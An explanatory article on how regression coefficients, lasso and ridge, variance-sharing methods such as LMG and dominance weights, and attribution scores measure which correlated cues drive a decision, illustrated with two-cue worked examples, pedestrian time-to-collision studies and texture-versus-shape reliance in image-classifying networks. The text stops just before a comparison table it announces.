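# Finding which cues drive a decision when the cues are correlated: regression, feature attribution and perception experiments

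## What it means for a cue to drive a decision

A cue is a measurable property of an input that a decision may depend on, such as the loudness of an approaching car or the texture of an animal's coat in a photograph. A decision rule is the function that a person or neural network uses to turn cues into a response. Psychologists try to work out which cues people use, and machine learning researchers do the same for neural networks. They often answer with an attribution, a score for how much an input feature contributed to one decision or to decisions in general. The task is hard because cues in natural data are usually correlated. They rise and fall together, so different decision rules can produce nearly the same responses.

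A pedestrian at the kerb is judging when a car will arrive. As the car comes closer, its image on the retina grows, its sound gets louder and its distance shrinks. A pedestrian who goes by loudness will therefore agree with one who goes by image size about most cars. For *Visual, auditory, and audiovisual time-to-collision estimation among participants with age-related macular degeneration* (2025), DeLucia, Oberfeld and colleagues gave older adults this task in virtual reality. They describe correlation among most of the cues as generally unavoidable in such experiments.

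Image classification, in which a network assigns a photograph to a category such as cat or elephant, has the same difficulty. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) divide the cues into shape (contours and spatial arrangement), texture (repetitive patterns and fine surface detail) and colour. Most cats have both the shape and the fur of a cat, so a network could classify most of them correctly using either shape or texture. But in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) point out that a hairless cat's wrinkly skin looks more like an elephant's. A network that relies on texture may therefore misclassify a hairless cat.

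### Three questions behind the word "importance"

Someone who asks how important a cue was may be asking about the decision rule, the correct answer, or the world. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) separate these meanings in *Null importance* by asking what would make a feature irrelevant in each sense.

A decision rule's reliance on a cue is how much its output changes when that cue changes and the others stay fixed. To test a pedestrian's reliance on sound, an experimenter could replay the same approach with the volume turned up and see whether the pedestrian's estimate changes. Reliance depends only on the rule, not on which inputs are common.

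The amount of information a cue carries about the correct answer is a fact about the environment, and it would be the same even if nobody made a decision. It can be measured for the cue by itself (marginal association) or as what the cue adds to the other cues (conditional association). *xplainfi* (2026), which describes software for measuring feature importance, treats this difference as a central distinction among the available methods.

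Whether a cue drives a decision in the world depends on what would happen if someone changed the cue. Changing one cue usually changes others. For example, moving the car ten metres back also makes its image smaller and its sound quieter. Fitting a quieter engine changes the sound but not the arrival time, though it may well change the pedestrian's estimate of that time.

Psychologists who study judgement have long distinguished a cue's relation to the environment from its relation to the judge's decisions. Their lens model goes back to Egon Brunswik, and *Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information* applies it to nurses. A cue's ecological validity is its correlation with the patient's actual state, and its cue utilisation validity is its correlation with the nurse's judgement. The two can differ, since a nurse may rely on a cue that predicts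 little or overlook one that predicts a lot.

Neural networks can also rely more on a less informative cue. Hermann and colleagues built artificial datasets with two features. One indicated the correct label 90% of the time, and the other was less accurate but had a much stronger signal in the input. Once that signal was strong enough, the trained networks relied more on the less accurate feature. The researchers found a similar bias in a network that classified images of a circle and a square, with one feature encoded in the colour of each shape. The network relied more on the colour of the larger shape, even when it predicted the label less accurately. Purely linear models showed little of this bias, so a cue's accuracy is a fair guide to how much some systems rely on it, but a bad guide for others.

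A single measurement can also mix how much a network relies on a cue with how much useful information was removed. Burgert and colleagues suppressed one kind of cue at a time and recorded how much accuracy remained. A standard convolutional network (one that processes images through small local filters) kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they shuffled small patches of the image, which broke up local shape. They concluded that such networks rely mainly on local shape. In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) object that the drop in accuracy also depends on how much useful information each operation destroys. They estimated that damage separately and compared blurring with a distortion of shape at similar levels of damage. All five convolutional networks they tested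 then lost more accuracy to blurring, which suggests reliance on texture. Their objection to the unadjusted comparison holds, but their result doesn't cleanly overturn the earlier one, because they disrupted shape with a different operation and estimated damage from handcrafted image features that may miss information a network uses.

### Two cues and two decision rules

A small numerical example makes these differences exact, using a few statistical terms. The variance of a quantity is the average squared distance of its values from their mean, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. Standardising a cue means subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which gives it a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If cars on a road are 40 metres away on average, with a standard deviation of 10 metres, a car 50 metres away has a standardised distance of 1.

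The correlation between two cues is the average product of their standardised values. It runs from −1 to 1. A correlation of 0 means the cues have no straight-line relation, and a correlation of 1 means they rise and fall in exact proportion.

Explained variance, written R², is the share of a response's variance that a prediction accounts for. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the prediction errors' variance to the response's variance. When the prediction is the best-fitting straight line based on a single cue, R² is the squared correlation between that cue and the response.

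Now take two standardised cues, x1 and x2, with a correlation of 0.8. Rule A copies cue 1 and ignores cue 2. Rule B averages them:

A = x1

B = 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2

The variance of B is 0.25 + 0.25 + 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. The average product of the two outputs is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. Dividing this by the two standard deviations, 1 and √0.9, gives a correlation of about 0.95 between the outputs of A and B on natural inputs, so someone who saw only the responses could easily mistake one rule for the other.

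For the input (1, −1), where cue 1 is high and cue 2 is low, rule A gives 1 and rule B gives 0. Such inputs are rare in natural data. If the cues follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, inputs near (1, 1) are about 85 times as common as inputs near (1, −1).

Under rule A, the reliance on cue 2 is zero, because changing x2 while x1 stays fixed does not change the output. The information in cue 2 can still be high. If the correct answer equals x1, cue 2 alone explains 64% of the variance in the correct answer, though it adds nothing once cue 1 is known.

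The effect of changing cue 2 in the world depends on why the cues are correlated, and we can't infer the reason from the number 0.8. If cue 2 causes cue 1, so that raising x2 by 1 raises x1 by 0.8, then raising x2 by 1 also raises the output of rule A by 0.8, even though the rule ignores cue 2. If cue 1 causes cue 2 instead, or a third factor causes both, the same change in x2 does not change the output. Grömping's *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition* illustrates this with two causal diagrams that lead to the same regression equation. In one of them, a variable with a coefficient of zero still influences the outcome through the other variables.

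### Where the usual measures agree and where they part

Regression fits a response as a weighted sum of predictors. Grömping lists several traditional measures of a predictor's importance in regression, including its squared correlation with the response, its squared standardised coefficient (the square of its weight when all variables are on a standardised scale), and the drop in R² when it is left out of the model. These measures all give the same result when the predictors are uncorrelated, but correlation can make them differ widely. The table applies them to the two rules, with the value for cue 1 before the value for cue 2.

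| Measure | A, correlation 0 | A, correlation 0.8 | B, correlation 0 | B, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared correlation with the output | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0.64 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.90 and 0.90 |
| Squared standardised coefficient | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.28 and 0.28 |
| R² lost without the cue | 1 and 0 | 0.36 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.10 and 0.10 |

When the correlation is 0, every measure gives the same two scores under each rule, and they add up to 1. At 0.8 the measures disagree. Under rule A, the squared correlation gives cue 2 a score of 0.64, although the rule never uses it. Leaving out cue 1, the only cue the rule uses, lowers R² by only 0.36, because cue 2 can stand in for most of it. Under rule B, the sum of the two scores ranges from 0.20 to 1.80, depending on the measure.

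The variance of rule B shows why the rule causes trouble. Each cue contributes 0.25 of the total 0.9 through its own weight, and the remaining 0.4 exists only because the cues vary together. Nothing about the rule determines which cue that 0.4 belongs to.

The same problem affects the lens model. If utilisation is measured as a plain correlation, cue 2 has a utilisation of 0.8 under rule A. *Brunswik’s fundamental principle explained* sets out a regression version of the model, which fits the true state and the person's judgement as separate weighted sums of the same cues. In the two-cue example, this version would correctly give cue 2 a weight of zero in the judgement.

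Measures disagree in a similar way on real data. When participants in the car study could only see the vehicle, the average regression coefficient for optical size was indistinguishable from zero. But DeLucia and colleagues also used a measure based on explained variance, which placed optical size not far below the leading cue, particularly among participants with impaired vision. *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (2025) reports a worse case from simulations. When some features were more strongly correlated than others, a common score for tree-based models ranked pure noise features above the features that produced the outcome.

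The same choice arises with attribution methods for machine learning models. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They applied two versions of one attribution method, which give identical scores when features are independent. In these data, one version gave body mass index a score of zero because the model did not use it, while the other gave it a nonzero score because it is correlated with features the model did use. Chen and colleagues argue that each version is right for its own purpose. A loan applicant who wants to know what to change needs attributions that describe the bank's model, whereas a biologist looking for genes behind a drug response needs attributions that describe the data.

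The agreement in the table holds because rules A and B are weighted sums. When cues interact, agreement can fail even if the cues are uncorrelated. Raskutti and colleagues give the example of two independent coin flips where the correct answer is "yes" if exactly one coin shows heads. The two flips together determine the answer, although neither gives any information about it alone.

### Why natural data may not identify the rule

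At a correlation of 0.8, an observer with enough observations can still tell rule A from rule B, because the cues differ on some natural inputs. The outputs of the two rules differ by 0.5·(x1 − x2), which has variance 0.5·(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the cues. If responses contain random noise, the number of observations needed grows in proportion to 1/(1 − ρ), so the observer needs five times as many at a correlation of 0.8 as at 0, and a hundred times as many at 0.99.

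At a correlation of 1, no number of natural inputs is enough to distinguish rule A from rule B, because the standardised cues are always equal and the two rules give the same output. Any rule that gives weight w to cue 1 and 1 − w to cue 2 also gives that output, including a rule that ignores cue 1. Statisticians call this an identification problem, meaning that the data fit many rules equally well. Raskutti and colleagues illustrate it using rule B with duplicated cues. Neither cue adds information once the other is known, yet the rule depends on both, since it gives 0 for the input (0, 0) and 1 for the input (2, 0), which never occurs in the natural data.

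A milder form of this occurs in practice. DeLucia and colleagues left the rate of change in optical size out of their analysis because it was highly correlated with cues already in the model.

A researcher can tell the rules apart by presenting inputs that break the correlation, as an experimenter does by setting each cue independently. This is easy with a network, which can be given any input, but (1, −1) is off-distribution, meaning that the training data almost never contain that combination of feature values. A weighted sum applies the same weights to such an input as to any other, whereas a network may respond to it differently than to familiar inputs. Whether the difference between the rules matters depends on the use. Rules A and B give nearly the same decisions as long as the cues vary together, but different ones when that changes, for instance when quiet electric cars replace loud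 ones.

The methods in the following sections differ mainly in which of the three questions they answer. Regression coefficients, perception experiments and regressions fitted to a network's decisions are meant to measure reliance, while shares of explained variance and training without a feature come closer to measuring information. Shapley values and permutation can answer either question, depending on how the analyst fills in or shuffles the missing feature. Reliance and information differ completely when a feature helps a decision without carrying any signal. Comparisons between people and networks therefore need to address the same question for both, preferably with the same inputs. Answering the question about the world requires either an intervention or assumptions about what causes what, because a score computed from the responses alone is not enough.

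## Regression coefficients as cue weights

A regression estimates the weight of each cue from a record of many decisions. The researcher lists the cue values and the response for every decision, then finds the weighted sum of cues that comes closest to the responses. With two cues, the sum is

fitted response = w0 + w1·x1 + w2·x2

Ordinary least squares, the standard method, chooses the weights that minimise the sum of squared differences between fitted and actual responses. The weight w1, a regression coefficient, is the change in the fitted response when cue 1 rises by one unit and the other measured cues stay fixed. If the decision rule is a weighted sum of the cues in the regression, this coefficient equals the rule's reliance on cue 1. If the cues interact, the reliance on one cue depends on the value of the other, and a single coefficient can only give a kind of average of that reliance.

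For two standardised cues with correlation ρ, the least-squares weights satisfy two equations. Here c1 and c2 are the average products of the response with cue 1 and cue 2:

c1 = w1 + ρ·w2

c2 = ρ·w1 + w2

So each cue's association with the response consists of its own weight plus a part that it owes to the other cue. Solving for the weights removes that part:

w1 = (c1 − ρ·c2) / (1 − ρ²)

w2 = (c2 − ρ·c1) / (1 − ρ²)

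Rule A, which copies cue 1, has c1 = 1 and c2 = 0.8, so the weights are (1 − 0.64)/0.36 = 1 and (0.8 − 0.8)/0.36 = 0. Rule B, which averages the cues, has c1 = c2 = 0.9, so each weight is 0.18/0.36 = 0.5. Regression recovers both rules exactly if the researcher has plenty of responses and has measured every relevant cue without error.

### Yes-or-no responses

Some responses are choices, such as whether a pedestrian crosses or waits. A weighted sum can fall below 0 or rise above 1, so it makes a poor model of a probability. Logistic regression instead sets the weighted sum equal to the logarithm of the odds, where p is the probability of crossing and the odds are p/(1 − p):

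log(p / (1 − p)) = w0 + w1·x1 + w2·x2

A coefficient of 1 means that raising the cue by one unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. This would raise a pedestrian's chance of crossing from 50% to 73%, but a chance that was already 95% would rise only to 98%.

Logistic coefficients also depend on how consistent a person is. Suppose two pedestrians both cross whenever cue 1 plus random noise exceeds zero. If one has twice as much noise, that person's coefficient will be half as large, although neither uses any other cue. Comparing the ratios of one person's weights is therefore safer than comparing the raw weights of different people. If someone follows cue 1 with no noise, no finite coefficient fits best, because a larger one always improves the fit.

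### What correlation costs

Correlated cues make the weights less certain. Cue 2 predicts part of cue 1, and the remainder, x1 − ρ·x2, has a variance of 1 − ρ². The coefficient of cue 1 is the slope of the response on this remainder alone, a result known as the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, which has its own chapter in Ding (2024), *Linear Model and Extensions*. The less the remainder varies, the harder it is to estimate the slope. With n responses and random response noise of variance σ², the variance of the estimated weight is approximately

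σ² / (n·(1 − ρ²))

The factor 1/(1 − ρ²) is the variance inflation factor. With more than two cues, the R² from regressing one cue on all the others replaces ρ². The standard error, which is the typical size of the estimation error, is multiplied by the square root of the factor. With a noise variance of 1 and 100 responses, the standard error is 0.10 for uncorrelated cues, 0.17 at a correlation of 0.8 (1.67 times as large) and 0.32 at 0.95 (3.2 times as large).

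The errors in the two weights also tend to offset each other. At a correlation of 0.95, a sample of responses from rule A could easily give weights of 1.3 and −0.3 instead of 1 and 0. The sum is still correct, but the unused cue appears to have a negative effect. Liao (2012) lists such illogical signs as a symptom of collinearity, along with estimates that change a lot after small changes in the data.

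The condition index measures how uneven this uncertainty is. It is the square root of the ratio of the largest eigenvalue of the cues' correlation matrix to the smallest. Each eigenvalue measures how much the cues vary along one direction. For two cues with correlation ρ, the eigenvalue is 1 + ρ for the direction in which the cues rise together and 1 − ρ for the direction in which one rises as the other falls. At a correlation of 0.8, the condition index is √(1.8/0.2) = 3, so the standard error of the difference between the weights is three times that of their sum.

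Researchers usually start to worry about collinearity at a condition index of 30. According to the SAS documentation, Belsley, Kuh and Welsch proposed in 1980 that values from 30 to 100 indicate moderate to strong collinearity. In the study of pedestrians judging when a car would arrive, DeLucia and colleagues reported maximum values of 8.03 when participants only heard the car, 12.9 when they only saw it and 21.0 when they did both. All three are below 30, but that is weak reassurance because, with just two cues, an index of 30 corresponds to a correlation of 0.998 and standard errors 15 times as large as they would be if the cues were uncorrelated. An index of 12.9 would still mean a correlation of about 0.99 and standard errors 6.5 times as large. These conversions are only rough for the car study, which used four or more cues.

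Fixed limits on the variance inflation factor can also cause needless alarm. O'Brien (2007), in *A Caution Regarding Rules of Thumb for Variance Inflation Factors*, objects to distrusting a regression just because its factor is above 4 or 10. He compares a regression with a factor of 1.25, 100 cases and an R² of 0.40 to one with a factor of 20, 397 cases and an R² of 0.90. The second estimates the coefficient more precisely, because its larger sample and lower noise outweigh the collinearity. He also warns that the usual remedies, such as dropping a cue, can do more harm than the collinearity.

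### Leaving out a cue

Omitting a cue from the regression biases the remaining weights most when the decision depends on the omitted cue. If a researcher regresses the output of rule A on cue 2 alone, cue 2 gets a weight of 0.8, although the rule ignores it. In general, omitting cue 1 changes the weight of cue 2 from w2 to w2 + ρ·w1, where ρ·w1 is the part of cue 1's effect that cue 2 can predict.

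Omitted-cue bias occurs when a regression leaves out a cue that affects the decision and is correlated with the included cues. The regression output does not show this bias. Grömping defines the "true" coefficients of a regression with missing variables as including it, because the estimates approach those values as the sample grows. If participants in the car study used the rate of change in optical size, which the analysis left out, some of its weight would be assigned to the included cues. When participants had only visual information about the car, they gave later arrival times for faster cars, with the other measured cues held fixed. DeLucia and colleagues had no immediate explanation for this. An omitted cue could produce such a coefficient, but so could a decision rule that isn't a weighted sum.

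### Measuring a cue badly

Suppose the researcher includes both cues but measures cue 1 with random error of variance 0.25. The measured cue then has a variance of 1.25. Its average products with cue 2 and with the response do not change, because random error is unrelated to both. For rule A, the equations become

1 = 1.25·w1 + 0.8·w2

0.8 = 0.8·w1 + w2

The solution is w1 = 0.36/0.61 ≈ 0.59 and w2 = 0.20/0.61 ≈ 0.33. Cue 2, which is unused, now has more than half the weight of cue 1, which determines every response. Cue 2 contains information about the true value of cue 1 that the noisy measurement has lost, so giving it weight improves the regression's fit.

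Psychologists would usually consider this measurement acceptable. Its reliability, the share of the measured variance that is not measurement error, is 1/1.25 = 0.8. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) describes 0.8 as conventionally acceptable for a multi-item scale and 0.4 as typical for a single question. At a reliability of 0.4, the weights for rule A would be 0.19 and 0.65.

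Westfall and Yarkoni illustrate the problem with simulated data on ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, both of which rise on hot days. Over 120 days, sales and deaths had a correlation of 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02. But when they controlled for people's ratings of the heat, which had a reliability of 0.4, a correlation of 0.33 remained. They repeated the simulation 10,000 times and found a spurious association in 92% of the runs.

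They also reported that false findings were most common at moderate reliability, which would suggest that a very poor measurement could be safer than a mediocre one. Zoh, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors*, traced this pattern to an assumption that both predictors are equally unreliable. They proved that when only the control variable contains error, the spurious association always grows as that variable's reliability falls. The two-cue example shows the same relationship. With error variance v in cue 1, the weight of cue 2 is 0.8·v/(0.36 + v), which rises from 0 towards 0.8 as v grows. Since 0.8 is the weight of cue 2 when cue 1 is missing, adding noise to cue 1 has the same effect on that weight as partly omitting cue 1.

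Measurement error can also hide a cue that a rule uses. If the rule were x1 − 0.5·x2, the same error of variance 0.25 would change the weight of cue 2 from −0.5 to −0.17. *The impact of imprecisely measured covariates on estimating gene-environment interactions* reports that in epidemiology, error in one variable can likewise move the estimated effect of another away from zero or towards it.

Errors in cue values affect the weights differently depending on whether the decision-maker or the researcher makes them. If a pedestrian misperceives a distance that the researcher knows exactly, the misperception adds noise to the response, which makes the weights less certain but doesn't bias them. Virtual reality therefore has an advantage over field observation, since the software sets the physical cues. DeLucia and colleagues could treat unexplained variation in responses largely as internal noise.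 Their 145 regressions, one for each participant and condition, had a median R² of 0.77, with a range from 0.09 to 0.95. A researcher who estimates the "texture" of a photograph with a formula can't rule out bias, because the formula may capture only part of the texture that a network uses.

### Putting cues on different scales

The size of a raw coefficient depends on the cue's unit. Suppose cue 1 is the distance of a car, with a standard deviation of 10 metres, and cue 2 is its actual arrival time, with a standard deviation of 2 seconds. Rule B gives the two standardised cues equal weight. In raw units, its weights are 0.05 per metre and 0.25 per second, so time seems five times as important. Recording distance in centimetres would make time seem 500 times as important without changing the rule.

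Standardising the cues removes this arbitrariness, and DeLucia and colleagues did so before fitting their regressions. They also rescaled each participant's coefficients to an average absolute size of 1 so that they could compare patterns of weights between people.

But standardised weights depend on how much the inputs vary as well as on the decision rule. If the same pedestrian sees cars whose distances have a standard deviation of 20 metres, the raw weight stays at 0.05 per metre. The weight per standard deviation doubles from 0.5 to 1, so distance now seems twice as important as time. Two studies can therefore report different standardised weights for people who make decisions in the same way.

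### Ridge and lasso

Ridge regression and the lasso reduce the uncertainty that comes with correlated cues by adding a penalty for large weights. Ridge penalises the squares of the weights, while the lasso penalises their absolute sizes. With a penalty of 0.1, the two methods minimise the following quantities, where MSE is the mean squared error of the fitted responses:

Ridge: ½·MSE + ½·0.1·(w1² + w2²)

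Lasso: ½·MSE + 0.1·(|w1| + |w2|)

Both penalties depend on the cues' units, so researchers usually standardise the cues first. For rule A with unlimited data, ridge gives weights of about 0.81 and 0.14, and the lasso gives 0.9 and 0.

*Ridge Regularization* (2020) explains that ridge shrinks the weights most along the directions in which the cues vary least. Ridge multiplies the least-squares estimate along each direction by that direction's eigenvalue divided by the sum of the eigenvalue and the penalty. In the two-cue example, the sum of the weights shrinks by a factor of 1.8/1.9 ≈ 0.95 and their difference by a factor of 0.2/0.3 ≈ 0.67. Under rule A the sum and the difference are both 1, so they shrink to 0.95 and 0.67, giving weights of 0.81 and 0.14. The standard error of the difference also falls by a third. *High-Dimensional Data with Measurement Error* (2026) describes this as accepting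 some bias in exchange for less variance, which often reduces total error.

Ridge's bias consistently makes the weights of correlated cues more equal. It barely changes the weights of rule B, which become 0.47 each, but it makes rule A look a little like rule B. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, call this tendency the grouping effect. If two cues are identical, ridge always gives them identical weights, whatever the true rule.

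The lasso can set a weight to exactly zero. Under rule A with w1 = 0.9, the remaining error is 0.1·x1, and its average product with cue 2 is 0.08. Raising w2 slightly above zero would therefore reduce the error term at a rate of 0.08 but increase the penalty at a rate of 0.1, so w2 stays at zero. The ridge penalty is flat at zero, so the same small gain is enough to give cue 2 some weight.

This zero is correct, but it depends on the rule being simple. *A Stable Lasso* (Nouraie, Zhu and Muller, 2025) notes that the lasso may fail to separate an irrelevant variable from relevant ones it is highly correlated with, however much data there is. For example, suppose a rule adds two uncorrelated cues and ignores a third that has a correlation of 0.6 with each. With the same penalty and unlimited data, the lasso gives the two relevant cues weights of 0.86 each and the ignored cue a weight of 0.07.

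When a rule uses two highly correlated cues, which of them the lasso keeps can depend on chance. If the cues in rule B have a correlation of 0.99, the lasso gives them equal weight with unlimited data. In a finite sample, one cue will happen to match the responses slightly better, and once it is in the model, the other explains almost nothing more. The lasso drops the weaker cue if the two cues' average products with the response differ by about 0.009 or more. With 100 responses and noise of variance 1, the difference is larger than that in roughly half of all samples. At a correlation of 0.8, the difference would have to reach 0.2, which almost never happens.

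In *Cluster Stability Selection*, Faletto and Bien (2022) proved a version of this for two equally good stand-ins for a hidden variable. The lasso tends to select one of the two, with equal probability, and then a weaker but unrelated feature. In the proof, the two stand-ins become more alike as the sample grows. Repeating the lasso on random halves of the data, a common way to check its stability, makes the ranking worse, because each stand-in appears in about half of the runs while the weaker feature appears in nearly all of them. They propose counting how often the lasso selects at least one member of a correlated group. This shows that the group matters, but not which member the decision depends on.

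DeLucia and colleagues also used the lasso, repeating it 20 times for each participant and condition. They chose the penalty by cross-validation, which tests how well each candidate penalty predicts trials left out of the fit. Among participants with impaired vision who only saw the car, the lasso kept optical size almost as often as the actual arrival time, but kept distance less often. General dominance weights, which divide up explained variance, were about the same for distance and optical size. These two cues were especially highly correlated, and the lasso tends to drop one of a similar pair, which may explain the disagreement. The repetitions split the same trials in different ways, so they don't test whether the lasso would keep the same cues with new trials.

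### What more data repairs

Collecting more responses reduces sampling error even when the cues remain correlated, but it doesn't remove the bias from a missing or badly measured cue. The table shows the weight of cue 2, which should be 0, when the responses equal the output of rule A plus noise of variance 1.

| Regression | Weight of cue 2 with unlimited data | Standard error, 100 responses | Standard error, 10,000 responses |
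|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues, exact | 0 | 0.17 | 0.017 |
| Cue 2 only | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.012 |
| Both cues, error of variance 0.25 in cue 1 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.015 |

Omitting cue 1 from the regression gives the largest bias but the smallest standard error, because it also removes the collinearity. With error in cue 1, a standard test at the 5% level would give a false positive for cue 2 in a little over half of samples of 100 responses and in about 99% of samples of 400.

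Westfall and Yarkoni found the same pattern in realistic cases. With a reliability of 0.8, the rate of false findings was 9% for a study of 300 people with correlations of 0.4, and 25% for a study of 30,000 people, even though the correlations in the larger study were only 0.2. At a reliability of 0.4, the rate in the larger study rose to 76%.

A researcher who knows the size of the measurement error can correct for it. In the two-cue example, subtracting 0.25 from the measured variance of cue 1 restores the weights 1 and 0. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which account for the reliability of each measurement but need a good estimate of it, for instance from repeated measurements. An omitted cue is harder to correct for, because the data contain no record of it. The researcher has to measure it, hold it constant, or run an experiment that varies the other cues independently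 of it.

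## Sharing explained variance among correlated cues

Researchers often want to report what percentage of the explained variation in responses comes from each cue, instead of reporting weights. Coleman (2022), in *The Importance of Variable Importance*, quotes a working definition of relative importance as a predictor's proportionate contribution to R², both by itself and in combination with the other predictors. When the cues are correlated, there is no unique way to divide the explained variation among them.

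### Variance that belongs to no single cue

If a rule gives two standardised cues the weights w1 and w2, the variance of its output is

w1² + w2² + 2·ρ·w1·w2

*Decomposition of Explained Variation in the Linear Mixed Model* (2022) calls the squared weights direct contributions and the last term a joint contribution. For rule B, which averages the cues, the joint contribution is 0.4 out of a total of 0.9. Statisticians still disagree about how to divide this term.

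Hoffman proposed a measure in 1960 that splits the joint contribution equally between the two cues. Each cue's share is then its weight multiplied by its average product with the output. Under rule B, each cue gets 0.45. But the joint contribution can be negative, which can make a cue's share negative too. For the rule x1 − 0.5·x2, the direct contributions are 1 and 0.25 and the joint contribution is −0.8, so the total is 0.45. The cues' shares are 0.6 and −0.15, or 133% and −33% of the explained variance. Grömping rejects Hoffman's measure because it allows negative shares.

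### Averaging over orders of entry

Another approach is to add the cues to a regression one at a time and credit each with the rise in R² when it enters. These gains are never negative and sum to the full R², but they depend on the order in which the cues are added. When the responses equal the output of rule A, which copies cue 1, the gains are as follows.

| Order of entry | Gain from cue 1 | Gain from cue 2 |
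|---|---|---|
| Cue 1 first | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Cue 2 first | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Average | 0.68 | 0.32 |

Lindeman, Merenda and Gold proposed averaging over all orders in a 1980 textbook, and statisticians call the method LMG after them. For rule A with any correlation ρ, the shares are 1 − ρ²/2 and ρ²/2, as Cho and Joseph (2026), in *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects*, also derive. With p cues there are p! possible orders, and the share of cue j is

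LMG(j) = (1/p!) · sum over all orders of [R²(cues before j, plus j) − R²(cues before j)]

The gain from a cue depends on which cues entered before it, but not on the order in which they did so. The sum can therefore combine many orders. With three cues, the share of cue 1 is the average of three quantities:

- its R² when it is the only cue, R²(1)
- its average gain when added to one other cue, ½·[R²(1,2) − R²(2) + R²(1,3) − R²(3)]
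- its gain when added to both other cues, R²(1,2,3) − R²(2,3)

This average over model sizes is the general dominance weight, which Budescu introduced in 1993 and DeLucia and colleagues used in the car study. It always equals the LMG share. Grömping traces several other reinventions of the method, including hierarchical partitioning and Shapley value regression. Shapley value regression takes its name from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a group's winnings according to what each member adds, averaged over all the orders in which members could join. Here the members are cues and the winnings are R². Coleman credits Stufken with first pointing out this equivalence, in 1992.

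Combining orders saves a lot of work. Ten cues can enter in 3,628,800 orders but form only 1,023 non-empty subsets, each of which needs one regression. In general, p cues need 2^p − 1 regressions, so each added cue roughly doubles the number. Thirty cues, which Coleman says is common in marketing models, would need more than a billion. Chang and Chen (2025), in *Variable Selection Using Relative Importance Rankings*, calculated dominance weights in simulations with 10 predictors but found the method too computationally demanding with 100 or more.

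The same averaging works for rules that aren't weighted sums. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss and Prieur, 2017) studies Art Owen's version, which replaces R² with the share of output variance explained by the best possible prediction from a set of inputs. In the earlier example of two coin flips, where the answer is "yes" if exactly one shows heads, each flip gets a share of 0.5. A linear regression on the two flips would have an R² of 0, so there would be no explained variance to divide between them.

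### Where the unused cue's share comes from

Rule A has no joint contribution, because w2 is 0. The 0.32 that LMG assigns to cue 2 must therefore come from somewhere else. Grömping's formula for two cues makes the source visible. For standardised cues, the variance assigned to cue 2 is

w2² + ρ·w1·w2 + ½·ρ²·(w1² − w2²)

The first two terms are the direct contribution and half of the joint contribution. The third term moves variance from the cue with the larger weight to the one with the smaller weight. Under rule A, it moves ½ × 0.64 × 1 = 0.32 from cue 1 to cue 2. As the correlation approaches 1, each cue's share approaches 50%, even though cue 2 has no weight in the rule.

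The shares also depend on which cues the researcher lists. Suppose the researcher records cue 2 twice under different names, while the rule and its inputs stay the same. Cue 1 now enters before both copies in only a third of the orders, so its share falls from 0.68 to 0.57. With ten copies of cue 2, it falls to 0.42.

### Should a cue with no weight get no share?

Grömping sets out four criteria for dividing up explained variance:

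- Proper decomposition: the shares add up to the explained variance.
- Non-negativity: no share is below zero.
- Exclusion: a predictor with a coefficient of zero gets a share of zero.
- Inclusion: a predictor with a nonzero coefficient gets a nonzero share.

LMG meets all of them except exclusion. Barry Feldman, who proposed an alternative method in 2005, treated all four as strict requirements and considered a predictor with a zero coefficient spurious. Grömping agrees that exclusion is reasonable when the aim is prediction and the regression contains every predictor that matters. But she doesn't accept it as a general requirement when the question is causal.

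Her argument uses the two causal diagrams mentioned earlier, each with three correlated predictors and an outcome. In the first, X1 influences X2 and X3, and all three influence the outcome directly. If we delete the direct arrow from X1 to the outcome, X1's coefficient becomes zero, but X1 still affects the outcome through X2 and X3, so there is no reason to give it a share of zero. The second diagram swaps the roles of X1 and X2, so that X2 influences X1 and X3. Deleting the direct arrow from X1 again makes its coefficient zero, but this time X1 has no effect on the outcome, and a share of zero is appropriate. Both diagrams lead to the same regression equation, so we can't use the regression to determine which is right. Grömping therefore sees the equalising term in LMG as a precaution against uncertainty about the causal structure.

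In the two-cue example, variation in cue 2 produces 64% of the variance in rule A's output if cue 2 causes cue 1, and none of it if cue 1 causes cue 2. Cue 2's LMG share of 0.32 is the average of 0.64 and 0, so the precaution amounts to a compromise that is wrong in both cases. The share is also too high if a third factor causes both cues, as the distance of an approaching car affects both its loudness and its image size. Grömping's defence therefore works best when one cue may plausibly cause another, and it gives no reason to use LMG to find out which cues a decision rule relies on.

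Other statisticians consider the violation of exclusion a fault. *Shapley effects and proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2023) lists "Shapley's joke" and "correlation distortion" among its names, and warns that it can mislead researchers who want to know which model inputs they can safely hold fixed. Cho and Joseph discuss the same case as rule A and call the unused input's positive share undesirable.

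### Feldman's proportional method

Feldman's proportional marginal variance decomposition (PMVD) averages the same gains as LMG but weights the orders unequally. After each cue enters, the remaining cues can still explain some additional variance. An order's weight is inversely proportional to the product of these remaining amounts, so orders that explain most of the variance early count the most.

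With two cues, the only remainder is the gain from the cue that enters last. Under rule A, cue 2 adds nothing after cue 1, so the order with cue 1 first gets all the weight, and the shares are 1 for cue 1 and 0 for cue 2. (The division by zero here stands for the limit as the gain approaches zero.) The table compares the methods for rules A and B and for a rule that gives cue 2 a small weight. Each entry lists cue 1's share first.

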